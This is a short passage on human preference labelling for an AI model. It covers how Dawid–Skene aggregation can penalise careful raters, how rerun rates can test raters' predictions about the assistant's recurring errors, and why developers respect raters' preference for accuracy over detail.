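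Statistical corrections carry the same risk. If nine raters skim a summary and the tenth checks its totals, the tenth will often disagree with the rest. The Dawid–Skene model may then estimate a high error rate for the careful rater and give that rater's labels less weight, when they should get more.

Developers can largely answer this objection for beliefs about fixed faults, because they can measure how often an error recurs. Suppose raters look at 50 errors and predict, on average, that the assistant would repeat each one 60% of the time. If it repeats them 58% of the time in reruns, the raters understand the assistant well, and there is no false belief to correct. If it repeats them only 15% of the time, the developer has good reason to tell the raters and to look for excessive penalties in their labels. The developer should compare predictions with reruns separately for each kind of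 error, since raters could be right about arithmetic errors and wrong about citation errors.

A rater's prediction of the assistant's future mistakes shouldn't affect a preference label, even if the prediction is accurate, but it does justify warning users, fixing the assistant, or keeping handwritten invoices away from it.

Rerunning a prompt can show how often the assistant makes an error, but not how bad the error is. If raters know that the assistant swaps digits only once in 20 attempts and still prefer a less detailed summary with correct totals, they may care more about accuracy than detail. A developer who corrected that preference would be overruling the raters' judgment of what makes a good answer.
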